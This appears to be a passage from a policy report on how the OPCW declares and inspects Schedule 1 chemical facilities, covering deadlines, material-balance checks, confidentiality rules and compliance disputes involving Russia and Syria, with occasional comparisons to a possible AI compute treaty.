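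The Technical Secretariat set one out in March 2018, in the OPCW's *Guidelines for Verification of Cessation of Activities at Closed Schedule 1 Facilities* (2018). It applies to SSSFs and to protective facilities, since a state may operate only one of each at any time. The steps are as follows:

1. The state notifies the Secretariat that it will close the old site. The closure takes effect 180 days after the Secretariat receives the notice, unless the state names a later date.
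2. Within those 180 days, inspectors make a final inspection. They check the records and the site itself to find out what happened to the declared stocks of agent and, at an SSSF, to the declared equipment. They also return anything that the two sides had kept there under joint seal.
3. After the closure date the state stops filing declarations for the old site and the Secretariat stops planning inspections there.
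4. If the state wants a new site, it declares it at least 180 days before operations begin.
5. Inspectors make an initial inspection of the new site and collect the information for a facility agreement, the contract that sets the detailed inspection procedures.
6. The Secretariat and the state agree on a new contract or amend the old one, and the Executive Council approves it.
7. The new site begins operations.

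The final inspection has to take place before the closure date because the old facility agreement and the basis for regular inspections both lapse on that date. Inspectors may therefore leave weeks or months before the site formally closes. The guidelines describe the final inspection as the Secretariat's practice, and the Verification Annex does not require it.

If a state followed the steps in order, it would have no SSSF for at least six months after the closure. Meanwhile, it could use its stock of Schedule 1 chemicals or import more, and if it also had a protective facility, it could keep making up to 10 kg a year there. The guidelines do not cover whether a state may shorten this gap by declaring the new site while the old one is still running. The treaty restricts where a state produces, so it does not appear to forbid building the new site early.

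The final inspection may also take place before a state has finished dismantling the old site. The state may then invite the Secretariat back to confirm that the work is complete, but the guidelines describe this visit as a voluntary transparency measure. Without that visit, the OPCW has its inspectors' observations from the final inspection and the state's account of what happened afterwards.

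## What a state must declare

Inspectors visit a Schedule 1 site only occasionally, and between visits the OPCW relies on what the state reports. The state must send the Technical Secretariat a forecast of each site's production and, later, an account of what the site made.

### The calendar

Part VI of the Verification Annex, available on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, sets the deadlines. The table applies them to activity in 2026.

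| What the state sends | Deadline | Date for activity in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Technical description of a new site | At least 180 days before it operates | 2 January, if it opens on 1 July |
| Notice of a planned change to a declared site | At least 180 days before the change | 2 January, if the change is on 1 July |
| Forecast for each site | At least 90 days before the year begins | 2 October 2025 |
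| Notice of a transfer between members, from both states | At least 30 days before the transfer | 1 June, for a shipment on 1 July |
| Account of the past year for each site | Within 90 days of the year's end | 31 March 2027 |
| Account of the past year's transfers | Within 90 days of the year's end | 31 March 2027 |

The technical description of an SSSF includes the site's precise location, an inventory of equipment and detailed diagrams, so the Secretariat can add up the declared vessel volumes before sending inspectors. For a smaller site, the state describes the relevant parts of the building in whatever detail the Secretariat requests, and it must identify the site that does protective work. A state that joins the Convention with a site already running has 30 days to describe it.

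The forecast lists each chemical the state expects to make, with its quantity and purpose. Smaller sites must also give the periods of the year when they expect to produce. An SSSF does not have to, although it may make a hundred times as much. Dates would help inspectors arrive during production, and the annex gives no reason for the difference. A site may make more than it predicted if it stays within its limits, but a smaller site may not make a Schedule 1 chemical that the state has not declared.

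Both states give notice of a transfer and report it again after the year ends, so the Secretariat can compare the sender's figures with the receiver's. The annual report gives the quantity, recipient and purpose of each transfer. The members have relaxed the 30-day rule in one case, allowing notice as late as the time of transfer for 5 milligrams or less of saxitoxin sent for medical or diagnostic purposes.

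### What the annual account contains

The account of the past year is the most detailed of the regular declarations. For each Schedule 1 chemical that an SSSF produced, acquired, consumed or stored, the state must give:

- the chemical's name, structural formula and registry number;
- the quantity produced and the methods used;
- the names and quantities of any scheduled precursors that went into it;
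- the quantity consumed at the site, and for what purposes;
- the quantity received from or shipped to other sites in the country, with the recipient and purpose of each shipment;
- the largest quantity stored at any time in the year;
- the quantity stored at the end of the year.

The state also reports any changes to the site since its last technical description. These figures and the previous year's closing stock are enough to check whether the amounts add up, and inspectors can then compare the figures with the site's own records.

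The smaller sites report slightly less. They don't have to list what they received from other sites in the country, only what they sent out. Suppose a protective laboratory starts the year with nothing, makes 2 kg, receives 3 kg from the SSSF, uses 4 kg and ends with 1 kg. Its account shows 2 kg made, 4 kg used and 1 kg left, which looks impossible because the 3 kg it received appears only in the SSSF's account. Sites that work on medicine or research may also leave out their production methods, which drug companies might regard as trade secrets.

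The national total has a larger gap, because only sites that make Schedule 1 chemicals file an account. If an SSSF ships 50 kg to a test range, its account lists the range as the recipient, but the range does not have to tell the OPCW how much it used or how much it has left. The Secretariat can work out almost all of a state's acquisitions for the year from declared production, imports and withdrawals from old stocks. It can't do the same for the stock a state holds at a given moment, which is the figure the one-tonne holding limit applies to. A compute quota would have the same weakness if it covered a whole country but only some data centres had to report.

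### Counting at home

Each state has to track its own national total. The United Kingdom does this with licences. According to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026), anyone producing, possessing or using Schedule 1 chemicals needs a licence, with limited exemptions. Licence holders report their production and use each year. Officials use these licences, along with import and export licences, to keep the country's acquisitions and holdings under one tonne.

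In 2025, 11 British organisations held individual licences for pharmaceutical, medical or research purposes, and two of them were licensed to produce the chemicals. Only one British organisation filed a Schedule 1 account that year, for the SSSF at Porton Down, the government's defence laboratory in southern England. The two licensed producers presumably make less than 100 g a year each, if they make any, so Britain does not have to declare them. National officials therefore know of many more users than the OPCW does. The department publishes the number of licences but not the total weight of agent in the country, so outsiders can't tell how close Britain is to the one-tonne limit.

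Britain sent its forecast for 2026 on 20 August 2025, six weeks early, and its report on 2024 on 18 March 2025. It received one shipment of Schedule 1 chemicals from another member in 2025 and gave notice on time.

On 4 April 2025, it also sent the OPCW information on its 2024 chemical defence programme. Article X of the Convention requires every member to report yearly on its protective programmes, including members with no Schedule 1 site, such as a state that tests masks with imported agent.

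*Schedule 1 Information and Forms*, the American guidance for companies, covers other details that a treaty leaves to national rules. Firms are to give 200 days' notice of a new site, which leaves the government 20 days to pass the notice on. Only the weight of the agent in a mixture counts, so 10 kg of a 2% sarin solution counts as 200 g. Firms may ignore Schedule 1 chemicals that arise as unavoidable by-products or impurities at concentrations of 0.5% or less.

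The practical effect of a ceiling depends on counting rules such as the by-product rule, which exempts ordinary chemical plants from declaring traces but has no limit by weight. A plant that made 500 tonnes of a product containing 0.4% of a Schedule 1 impurity would produce two tonnes of that impurity, twice the national ceiling, and would not have to declare any of it. The risk is probably small, because someone would have to extract the impurity to use it as a weapon.

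### How punctual states are

Most states with Schedule 1 sites send their forecasts on time. The OPCW's *Status of Submission of Annual Declarations regarding Projected Activities and Anticipated Production* (2023) reports that 23 of 24 met the deadline in October 2023. Twenty-one of 24 met it in each of the next two years.

According to the OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2023 and 2024* (2025), three states submitted their forecasts for 2025 late. Finland was one day late, Iran was nine days late, and Serbia's forecast arrived on 27 March 2025. For 2026, the OPCW lists Finland, Serbia and Belgium as 11 to 34 days late.

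The accounts of past activity matter more because they contain the quantities. Belgium filed its Schedule 1 account for 2024 a day late, Singapore filed four days late, and Serbia filed on 22 July 2025. By the deadline of 31 March 2026, Iran, Serbia and Singapore had not filed any account for 2025, and only Singapore had warned the Secretariat of difficulties. The other 21 states that had forecast Schedule 1 activity for 2026 had filed at least part of their accounts for 2025.

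Punctuality is worse across all three schedules. The OPCW's *Status Report on the Timely Submission by States Parties of Declarations* (2025) counts 88 states that declared activities for 2023, of which 68 (77%) were on time. This figure overstates punctuality, because the Secretariat counts a whole submission as on time if one part of it arrives by the deadline. The number of late states was as high as 48 for declarations covering 2003 and fell to eight for 2018. It rose to 28 for 2019, when declarations were due in March 2020 as the pandemic spread, and was 20 for 2023.

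A missing declaration is harder to interpret than a late one, because a state with nothing to declare may say so but doesn't have to. When eight states that had declared activities for 2022 filed nothing for 2023, the Secretariat had to write to ask them whether they still had anything to declare.

The Secretariat tries to reduce late filing mainly through reminders, training and meetings with officials. In 2007 the Executive Council asked states that expected difficulties to warn the Secretariat early, but the status report lists only one state that did so for the 2023 accounts. The Secretariat has also set up a secure online system for confidential material. By 21 April the OPCW had received 72 accounts for 2025, 42 of them through this system (OPCW, 2026).

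These figures don't measure honesty, because a state can submit a false account on time. But a late account hampers inspectors, because until it arrives they can compare their findings only with the forecast.

### When the list of chemicals changes

In November 2019 the member states agreed to add the Novichok families to Schedule 1, and the change took effect on 7 June 2020. Until then a state could hold these agents for permitted purposes without declaring them or counting them towards the one-tonne limit, although using them as weapons was already illegal.

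The Convention has no specific rules for declaring newly listed chemicals. The Secretariat worked out an answer from the existing deadlines and published it in the OPCW's *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020). What a state had to do depended on its position on the day of the change:

| Position on 7 June 2020 | What the state had to declare | Deadline |
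|---|---|---|
| Declared site, already working with the new agents | Any changes to the site's description | 2 October 2020 |
| Undeclared site, already working with them | The site, if the work would continue in 2021 | 2 October 2020 |
| Declared site, planning to start | Any changes to the site's description | 180 days before the changes |
| New site, not yet operating | The site | 180 days before operations |

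Every state in the table also had to include the new agents in its annual declarations. The forecast for 2021 was due on 2 October 2020. The report on 2020, due on 31 March 2021, covered the new agents only from 7 June. States did not have to correct their forecasts for 2020, which they had sent before the members approved the change. From the day the change took effect, transfers of the new agents needed the usual notice.

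If a declared site had already changed its equipment, the Secretariat accepted a late notice and let the work continue. A strict reading of the 180-day rule could have forced the site to stop for half a year. An undeclared site could also keep working for almost four months after the change before the OPCW learned that it existed. It then had to get a facility agreement as soon as possible, whereas a new site must have one before it opens.

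This leniency was reasonable, because the alternative was to stop defensive research on agents that someone had just used in an attack. But it meant that the first accounts to cover the new agents were not due until three years after the Salisbury poisoning. An agreement that listed AI accelerators by model would need transition rules much more often, because chip makers bring out new designs every year or two.

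### Sites and activities that nobody declared

A state can fail to declare something by mistake. A university that makes 120 g of a listed toxin in a year instead of the 90 g it planned has crossed the 100 g threshold, and its government may not notice until later. The OPCW has separate procedures for cases the state reports itself and cases inspectors discover.

*Technical Secretariat's Procedure for Handling Cases of Previously Undeclared Schedule 1 Facilities* (OPCW, 2013) applies when a state voluntarily tells the Secretariat about a site or activity it should have declared. It followed a request from the Executive Council for such cases to be handled in a "transparent, prompt, and consistent manner".

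A few months later the Secretariat issued the OPCW's *Technical Secretariat's Procedure for Handling Cases of Schedule 1 Activities* (2013), for undeclared work that inspectors find at a site they are already visiting. The guidance on the 2020 additions shows how it works:

1. If the work took place in the previous year and is missing from that year's account, inspectors record a pending issue in their preliminary findings.
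2. The final report lists it as an "issue requiring further attention", and the Secretariat asks the state to amend its account.
3. The inspection file stays open until the state declares the work.

Inspectors treat an omission from the forecast more lightly. If they find current work that the state did not predict, they note it as information for a future declaration and ask the state to declare it. This makes sense because plans can change during the year, and the account later replaces the forecast.

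In both cases the immediate remedy is a corrected declaration. This encourages governments to admit honest mistakes, but a state caught leaving out a small quantity may have to do little more than file a correction. For serious breaches, the members can suspend a state's rights, as they did with Syria.

The two procedures also depend on the state coming forward or on inspectors already being at the right site. If a government secretly makes agent at an undeclared site, neither will begin until someone else finds the evidence.

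## How inspectors check the amounts

At a declared site, OPCW inspectors compare the state's figures with the agent in storage, the equipment on site and the laboratory's records. They follow procedures set out in the site's facility agreement between the state and the OPCW.

### The contract for each site

States that already had a site when they joined the Convention had 180 days to conclude an agreement for it. For the first members this deadline fell in late October 1997, but the member states did not approve the model for these agreements until more than a year later. The OPCW's *Model Facility Agreement for Schedule 1 Facilities* (1998) has 16 sections of standard terms and ten attachments, which the OPCW and the state fill in for each site. By 2012 every declared site had an agreement.

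The Dutch government has published a completed facility agreement, Overheid.nl's *Facility Agreement between the Kingdom of the Netherlands and the Organisation* (1998), for a laboratory in Rijswijk that belongs to the research organisation TNO and that the Netherlands declared as a protective facility. The OPCW may send at most four inspectors, with up to 150 kg of equipment, and both sides plan for a visit of 72 hours. The laboratory's working hours are nine to four on weekdays, and its staff will not handle highly toxic chemicals outside them. If the 72 hours cover three working days, the inspectors have about 21 hours in which they can have containers moved or samples taken.

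The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Schedule 1 Model Facility Agreement* is the American version of the model agreement and adds detailed rules on interviews, photographs and samples.

### What the inspectors have to establish

Part VI, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, gives inspectors more to check at the smaller sites (paragraph 28) than at an SSSF (paragraph 21), where their aim is only to verify the declared production and the one-tonne total. At the smaller sites they verify that:

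- the site makes no Schedule 1 chemicals except the declared ones;
- the state has correctly declared the amounts that the site produced, processed or consumed, and these amounts fit the needs of the declared purpose;
- nobody diverts the chemicals or uses them for other purposes.

In practice the difference is smaller than the treaty text suggests. Inspectors report on a form from the OPCW's *Revised Templates for Preliminary Findings and Final Inspection Reports* (2016), which the Secretariat revised again in 2024. At an SSSF, they use it to check the state's figures for consumption, shipments and stocks as well as production. But the SSSF form has no heading for whether the state needed that much agent. If a state made far more than it could justify and declared it honestly, another member would probably have to raise the matter.

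### From the notice to the storeroom

An inspection begins with a notice to the state. According to NACWC, India's national authority for the Convention, the notice gives the purpose and type of inspection, the site, the inspectors' names, the equipment they will bring, and where and when they will enter the country. The host checks the equipment on arrival and may exclude items, which the inspectors list in their report.

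At the site, staff brief the inspectors for up to three hours on the layout, the safety rules and any changes since the last visit. The inspectors present their plan, and the host may offer a tour. The inspectors are not allowed to operate the facility, so they ask the staff to run any equipment they need to see working.

On a routine inspection, inspectors have a right of access only to the declared facility, which may be a few rooms inside a much larger laboratory. The Dutch briefing for inspectors also describes other areas of the same building, but they can enter those only if the host agrees.

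Inside the declared facility, inspectors go from room to room, noting the main equipment and what the staff do there. At an SSSF, they also check the equipment item by item against the state's declared inventory. Under the model, they may attach markers to equipment and containers there to avoid missing anything or counting it twice, but they must remove the markers when the inspection ends.

### Weighing the agent

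The inspectors then check the stored chemicals. Their report gives the number of containers in stock, the number they chose to check, and whether the check was complete, partial or a spot check. Unless they checked everything, they also explain how they chose what to check.

Checking only a sample of containers saves time, but it can miss false entries, especially when there are few of them. Suppose a store holds 40 containers and the inspectors weigh ten at random. If the records are false for one container, the chance of finding it is 10 in 40, or 25%. If they are false for four containers, the chance of finding at least one is about 70%.

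For each chosen container the inspectors record the gross weight (the container with its contents) and the tare (the container alone). They subtract one from the other to get the net weight of the chemical and compare it with the site's records. In this invented example, a store holds three containers and the inspectors weigh them all:

| Container | Gross weight (kg) | Tare (kg) | Net weight (kg) | Records (kg) | Difference (kg) |
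|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.62 | 1.62 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 0.00 |
| B | 5.15 | 1.65 | 3.50 | 4.00 | −0.50 |
| C | 3.60 | 1.60 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.00 |
| Total | | | 9.50 | 10.00 | −0.50 |

The tare is the weak point in this method. Inspectors may have to take it from the site's records, because nobody wants to empty a flask of nerve agent just to weigh it. If the records gave container A a tare of 2.12 kg instead of 1.62 kg, the calculated net weight would be 3.50 kg, and half a kilogram of agent would go uncounted. Inspectors therefore record on the form which values they measured and which they took from records.

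### Making the books balance

The inspectors now have to explain the missing half kilogram. They use a material balance, a check that what came in equals what went out plus what is left:

expected stock = opening stock + produced + received − used − sent out

Suppose the inspectors arrive in June. According to the site's books, it had 6 kg on 1 January and has since made 12 kg, received nothing, used 5 kg and sent 3 kg to another laboratory. It should have 10 kg, but the containers hold 9.5 kg.

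The inspectors go through the laboratory notebooks and find a technician's record of taking 0.5 kg from container B last November for a decontamination trial. Nobody had entered the withdrawal in the stock ledger.

| Quantity (kg) | According to the ledger | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Stock on 1 January | 6.0 | 5.5 |
| Produced since then | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| Received | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Used | 5.0 | 5.0 |
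| Sent out | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Expected stock | 10.0 | 9.5 |
| Weighed stock | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Difference | −0.5 | 0.0 |

The site made as much agent as its books showed. But the state's declaration for last year understated consumption by 0.5 kg and overstated the closing stock by the same amount, so the inspectors ask the state to amend it. A weighed stock larger than expected would have been more worrying, because the site might have made or received agent without recording it.

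Inspectors can weigh only the chemicals present on the day they visit. For earlier years they rely on written records, in which each year's closing stock has to match the next year's opening stock. The report form has columns for the three previous years and the current year to date, where the state's declared figures for each chemical appear beside the inspectors' own.

The Dutch agreement shows which books a defence laboratory opens to inspectors. They include:

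- detailed inventories of the Schedule 1 chemicals;
- records of who received the chemicals and of who authorised each experiment;
- the stock controller's quarterly records of use, and a yearly summary of them;
- the log of the keys to the chemical stores;
- the parts of laboratory notebooks that deal with making the chemicals;
- records of incidents, without the names of those involved.

Several people keep these records for different reasons, so a false account would have to match all of them. For example, if the key log shows that someone opened the store on a day when the ledger shows no withdrawal, the inspectors can ask why.

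If the site made another 20 kg of agent, took it away and recorded none of it, the books would still match the containers, so a material balance would not reveal it. Inspectors can look for this in the precursor records. Suppose that making 1 kg of agent uses 2 kg of a listed precursor. The 12 kg that the site recorded would have used 24 kg, so if 64 kg of precursor is gone, the unexplained 40 kg is enough to have made the missing 20 kg of agent. But this check depends on accurate precursor records, and the amount of precursor needed varies from batch to batch.

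In the final report on an SSSF, the inspectors state the total production in grams or kilograms for each year under review and support their figures with the material balance. This is the OPCW's most direct check on the one-tonne limit, but it covers one site's production, not the national total.

### Samples

Inspectors can weigh a container to find out how much it holds, but they may need a sample to identify the contents. Normally the site's staff take the sample while the inspectors watch. At the Dutch laboratory, the state can analyse it under the inspectors' supervision, or the inspectors can use their own equipment while a government escort watches. The laboratory also offers its own instruments, which its operators run. If the stock is small, the inspectors must take care not to use it up.

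Under the American model, the host splits each sample into at least four parts if the inspectors ask. Staff or inspectors analyse one part on site, the inspectors may control a second for analysis at an outside laboratory, and the government and the site may each keep one. Both sides then have material to retest if they disagree about a result. The host may refuse to provide a sample, but it must explain why in writing and try to satisfy the inspectors in some other way.

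Inspectors probably do not take samples at every site. The report form's tables for samples and interviews are pre-filled with "N/A", which suggests that many inspections need neither. The OPCW counted six inspections with sampling and analysis in 2024 and none in 2021 or 2022, but these figures are for industrial plants and may leave out Schedule 1 sites.

### What happens to the findings

The inspectors give the inspected state their preliminary findings in writing and go through them with the site's staff. This meeting must end within 24 hours after the inspection ends. The state's representative countersigns the findings to confirm having read them, and the state may attach its own comments.

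The team leader then prepares the final report at the Secretariat. Unresolved matters become either "issues requiring further attention" or "uncertainties". Inspectors who disagree with their colleagues can attach their own observations.

In 2024, the OPCW carried out 200 inspections of Schedule 1 sites and the chemical industry. None produced an uncertainty, 11 produced issues requiring further attention, and in 108 the inspectors recommended that the state provide more information in its declarations. The OPCW does not publish separate figures for Schedule 1 sites, but the combined results fit a pattern of many incomplete declarations and few serious problems, at least at the sites that states declare.

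### Protecting military secrets

Defence laboratories have reasons to keep other information secret besides the amount of agent they hold, since their notebooks may show which mask filters fail, or how soon. To protect such information, the Convention lets inspectors see what they need but limits what they take away.

The Dutch agreement divides the documents the laboratory gives inspectors into three classes. Inspectors may take documents in the first class back to The Hague, where the OPCW protects each one at the level marked on it. They may use the second class freely on site but may not remove it. They may read the third class only under the supervision of a Dutch official or a member of the laboratory's staff. Before a document leaves the site, the laboratory may also black out sensitive passages unrelated to the inspection.

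Inspectors can leave copies of documents in a container that stays at the laboratory, under a seal that both sides apply. They note the seal numbers and the contents in their report, so a later team can check that nobody has opened the container and compare the copies with the current books to see whether any document has changed. Inspectors of a military data centre could use the same method for its operating logs.

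There are similar limits on what inspectors can hear and see:

- **Interviews.** Under the 1998 model, the host can insist that inspectors speak to staff only in the presence of a government representative. The American version also allows the government to ask for questions in advance, confine the interview to the purpose of the inspection and require a lawyer to attend.
- **Photographs.** The host or the site's staff take them at the inspectors' request. In the American version, both sides must be satisfied with a picture, and the government destroys any that fail in front of the inspectors.
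- **Analysis.** If inspectors want to test something that the Dutch laboratory says is not a scheduled chemical, Dutch officials will ask them to use "blinded" equipment. Such equipment reports whether a listed chemical is present without revealing what else is in the sample.

The interview rules limit what inspectors can learn, because an employee who knows about a secret programme is unlikely to mention it in front of a government official. The blinded equipment limits them much less, because they can still find out what they came to check.

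The inspectors' reports are confidential too, and the OPCW marks them as restricted, protected or highly protected where necessary. The 2016 form provides for two copies of the preliminary findings and one printed copy of the final report. Other governments therefore can't check the figures themselves and have to rely largely on the Secretariat's conclusion that a site is in order.

### How often inspectors come

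How often a site is inspected, and for how long, depends on the risk it poses, judged by the chemicals or quantities involved, the characteristics of the site and the work done there. The Convention does not set a fixed number of inspections. The OPCW carried out 11 Schedule 1 inspections a year from 2007 until at least 2012, and 11 again in 2024. With 28 sites, that is an average of one inspection per site about every two and a half years.

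Inspectors visit a much larger share of these sites than of other chemical sites, and they spend more time there. The table gives the OPCW's figures for 2024. The last row covers plants that make organic chemicals not on any of the schedules.

| Type of site | Inspections | Inspector-days | Inspector-days per inspection | Share of inspectable sites visited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 11 | 229 | 20.8 | 39% |
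| Schedule 2 | 42 | 755 | 18.0 | 18% |
| Schedule 3 | 10 | 98 | 9.8 | 3% |
| Other chemical production | 137 | 1,141 | 8.3 | 3% |

Schedule 1 inspections were 5.5% of the total but took about 10% of the inspector-days. Even so, checking two-fifths of the world's declared Schedule 1 sites took only 229 inspector-days, just under one person's working year of 230 days. A team of four at the Dutch laboratory would use only 12 inspector-days in the planned 72 hours, so either other inspections are longer or the OPCW's count includes travel and paperwork.

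Inspections have become less frequent, as Britain's record shows. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero lists 23 Schedule 1 inspections in the United Kingdom from 1997 to 2025. Fifteen were in the first 11 years and only eight in the next 18. This is partly because two British organisations filed Schedule 1 accounts each year until 2009 and only one has done so since. The most recent inspection, of the SSSF at Porton Down in 2025, left no issues unresolved.

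The inspectors have visited Britain in every odd-numbered year since 2013. Their report form covers the three previous years, so visits two years apart leave no period unchecked. But regular visits are easy to predict. A state that wanted to misuse its site could do so just after an inspection and have about two years to remove the evidence, though it would still have to falsify its records.

### Fifteen years without guidelines

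The Convention called for member states to approve guidelines on how often and how thoroughly to inspect Schedule 1 sites, but they did not do so until November 2012, more than 15 years after the treaty took effect. The decision records the steps that led to it but does not explain the delay.

The guidelines do not seem to have been urgent, since governments could see that inspections were taking place without them. In the meantime, the Secretariat chose which sites to inspect based on earlier inspection reports, declarations, official correspondence and facility agreements. It gave special attention to sites that had reported significant production or changes to their installations, and it inspected every new site. By 2012 inspectors had visited the 27 declared sites an average of 7.9 times each.

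The members had also been handling the guidelines for SSSFs and for the smaller sites as separate questions. In October 2010 the Executive Council agreed to consider them together, and the decision followed two years later. Under the decision, the Secretariat is to take into account a site's facility agreement, its declarations, earlier inspection findings and any relevant decisions by the members. The Secretariat was already using nearly the same list, so the members mostly approved existing practice, and they declared the question closed.

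The delay did little visible harm, partly because there are so few sites. An AI agreement might also start inspections before its members agree on all the rules for how often to inspect, if the inspectorate has enough discretion in the meantime. This would be harder with hundreds of data centres, because governments would argue more about whose sites the inspectors chose.

### The instruments that the treaty requires

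The Convention makes every declared Schedule 1 site subject to "monitoring with on-site instruments" as well as inspection (Part VI, paragraphs 22 and 29). These instruments could, for example, record whether anyone used the production equipment between visits. Without them, inspectors have only the site's records for those periods.

The OPCW seems never to have made monitoring with instruments a normal part of its work at Schedule 1 sites. The 1998 model agreement mentions monitoring instruments but adds the words "if any". The Dutch agreement refers to a list of them in Part D of an attachment, but the attachment ends at Part C. It also has "Not applicable" where it would list the equipment that inspectors could tag or seal. The 2016 report form for SSSFs has no place for instrument readings. The 2012 guidelines repeat the treaty's monitoring requirement in the preamble, but the decisions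 that follow deal only with inspections.

American rules are more explicit. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2015), the US agency that regulates private companies' sites under the Convention, states that monitoring with instruments "is not anticipated" there. CustomsMobile's copy of the rules, *On-site monitoring of Schedule 1 facilities* (2006), had the same wording in February 2026. These rules don't cover American military sites. The OPCW could still have installed instruments at some site, but together these documents make it unlikely that it did so widely.

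The OPCW can monitor a site remotely. It reported that in 2018 it had a remote monitoring system at four destroyed chemical weapons production facilities in Syria, and that its staff visited to check the equipment (OPCW, 2019). Syria had hidden its weapons programme for years, so other states had strong reasons to want constant surveillance there. They have much less reason to pay for it, or to press the host to accept it, at a small defence laboratory that has passed every inspection.

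Negotiators of a compute quota should expect the same pressure. If inspectors rely on instruments to measure how heavily a government uses its exempt chips, a general treaty clause will not be enough. The agreement for each site would have to name the instruments and exempt the site only while they work.

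## What the checks do not cover

The one-tonne ceiling applies to a whole country, but the OPCW checks it site by site. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Verification Annex, Part VI* does not require anyone outside the country to add up what it has acquired or find out how much it holds.

### Who checks which part of the total

| Part of the national total | What the OPCW learns | Who checks the amount |
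|---|---|---|
| Production at the SSSF and other declared sites | Yearly accounts, site records, weighed stock | OPCW inspectors |
| Production at laboratories making less than 100 g a year | Nothing | The state |
| Imports | Notices and yearly reports from both states | The Secretariat, on paper |
| Withdrawals from old weapons stocks | Amounts withdrawn during destruction | OPCW inspectors |
| Stock at declared sites | Yearly accounts, site records, weighed stock | OPCW inspectors |
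| Stock anywhere else | Shipments from declared sites, and imports | The state |

The first four rows make up the annual limit on acquisition, and outsiders can check all of it except the negligible output of the small laboratories.

Schedule 1 imports are easy to follow because there are so few. For 2023, 17 states declared 29 transfers of Schedule 1 chemicals, and in 28 cases both the sender and the receiver reported the shipment (OPCW report on 2024). Comparing the two states' reports works badly for chemicals that companies trade in bulk. Of 807 transfers of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals above the reporting threshold, 567 (70%) showed discrepancies. Tracking AI chip imports this way would probably produce results closer to those for Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals.

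The last two rows make up the holding limit, and the OPCW has much less information about them. For example, an SSSF might make 400 kg a year, use 20 kg itself and ship 380 kg to a military test range that uses 100 kg a year. Because the range files no account, the Secretariat can add up the shipments but cannot subtract what the range has used.

| End of year | Shipped to the range so far (kg) | Used there so far (kg) | Actual stock (kg) | Highest stock consistent with the accounts (kg) |
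|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 380 | 100 | 280 | 380 |
| 2 | 760 | 200 | 560 | 760 |
| 3 | 1,140 | 300 | 840 | 1,140 |
| 4 | 1,520 | 400 | 1,120 | 1,520 |

The state breaks the holding limit in the fourth year, although every account it has filed is true and it has never acquired more than 400 kg in a year. Inspectors at the SSSF would find nothing wrong. From the third year, an attentive official in The Hague would have reason to ask about the range, but routine inspections do not cover it.

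The same arithmetic shows that the gap is narrow. A state whose only declared site is a protective facility limited to 10 kg a year can't lawfully have made more than 300 kg there between 1997 and 2026. Its stock can't be near a tonne unless it imported a great deal or already had a large stock when it joined. The OPCW therefore has to trust the state on the holding limit mainly where there is an SSSF, and only eight states had one in 2012. For the 169 members with no declared site, the OPCW knows about imports and exports but not about stocks.

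### Russia

In each of the two most serious disputes about compliance with the Convention, other governments accuse a member of hiding chemical weapons from the OPCW. These disputes have little to do with the one-tonne allowance.

In September 2017 the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed all the chemical weapons it had declared, nearly 40,000 tonnes, but this could not cover anything Russia had left out of its declaration. Five months later Sergei Skripal, a former Russian military intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter Yulia were poisoned with a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury. Both survived, but a local woman, Dawn Sturgess, died in July 2018 after contact with the same agent. Britain blames Russian operatives, most recently in the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties* in November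 2026, but Russia denies it.

OPCW experts took their own samples at Britain's request and confirmed the British identification of the agent, but they did not say who had made it. Russian officials offered other explanations, and Russia's ambassador to the European Union suggested that the agent might have come from the laboratory at Porton Down, a few miles from Salisbury. Its chief executive rejected this but said that his scientists had not established where the agent was made, and Russian officials treated that as support for their doubts.

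Inspections of declared sites could not have settled the argument. Novichok agents were not added to Schedule 1 until June 2020, so until then Porton Down did not have to include any samples of them in its accounts. Even under the present rules, inspectors who weigh containers to the nearest ten grams would not notice the loss of a few milligrams, which can be enough to kill. The case against Russia comes from police and intelligence work. In September 2018 British prosecutors charged two men whom the government identified as Russian military intelligence officers.

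The Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny fell ill on a flight within Russia on 20 August 2020, and doctors in Berlin took over his treatment two days later. According to the Arms Control Association's *45 OPCW States Demand Answers About Navalny*, a German laboratory identified a Novichok agent, and the OPCW's laboratory and others in France and Sweden confirmed the finding from samples that an OPCW team had collected. Schedule 1 had grown to include Novichok families only ten weeks before Navalny fell ill, but according to The Moscow Times' *We Owe Nothing to Anyone* (2020), this agent resembled the listed ones and was not itself listed.

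Navalny died in a Russian prison in February 2024. According to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*, Britain considers it highly likely that Russia killed him with epibatidine, a toxin first found in a South American frog. Epibatidine is not in the schedules either. If Britain is right, none of the three poisons counted towards the one-tonne limit when Russia used it. All three were still chemical weapons, because the Convention defines them by purpose, but an attacker who picks an unlisted poison avoids every rule that depends on the schedules.

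Russia has mostly replied with accusations of its own. The Russian Foreign Ministry (2021) claimed that many Western countries had broken the Convention by studying such agents between 2000 and 2020. Research for protection is lawful, so this work would be a breach only if it had some other purpose. In a statement to the OPCW, Russia (2022) argued that Germany had to disclose any new toxic chemical it knew of that could serve as a weapon. Russia also said that it had asked the Secretariat to help clarify what was in Navalny's samples, and that the Secretariat had attached conditions meant for investigations of alleged use.

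In October 2021, 45 states put formal questions to Russia about Navalny under Article IX of the Convention, which lets any member ask another to clarify doubts about compliance. Russia rejected the use of the procedure, as Roul (2021) recounts, and put questions of its own to several Western governments. RFE/RL reported that Russia's reply ran to 235 pages. Meier and Kelle (2021) described the further steps then available under Article IX: the Director-General could set up a group of experts, the Executive Council could meet in special session, and after 60 days the members could take the matter to a special conference and from there to the UN Security Council, where Russia has a veto.

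### Syria

Syria joined the Convention in September 2013, weeks after a sarin attack on the Ghouta suburbs of Damascus and under threat of American air strikes. It declared 26 locations connected with chemical weapons. Other states removed and destroyed the declared chemicals, and the OPCW verified the destruction of all 27 declared production facilities.

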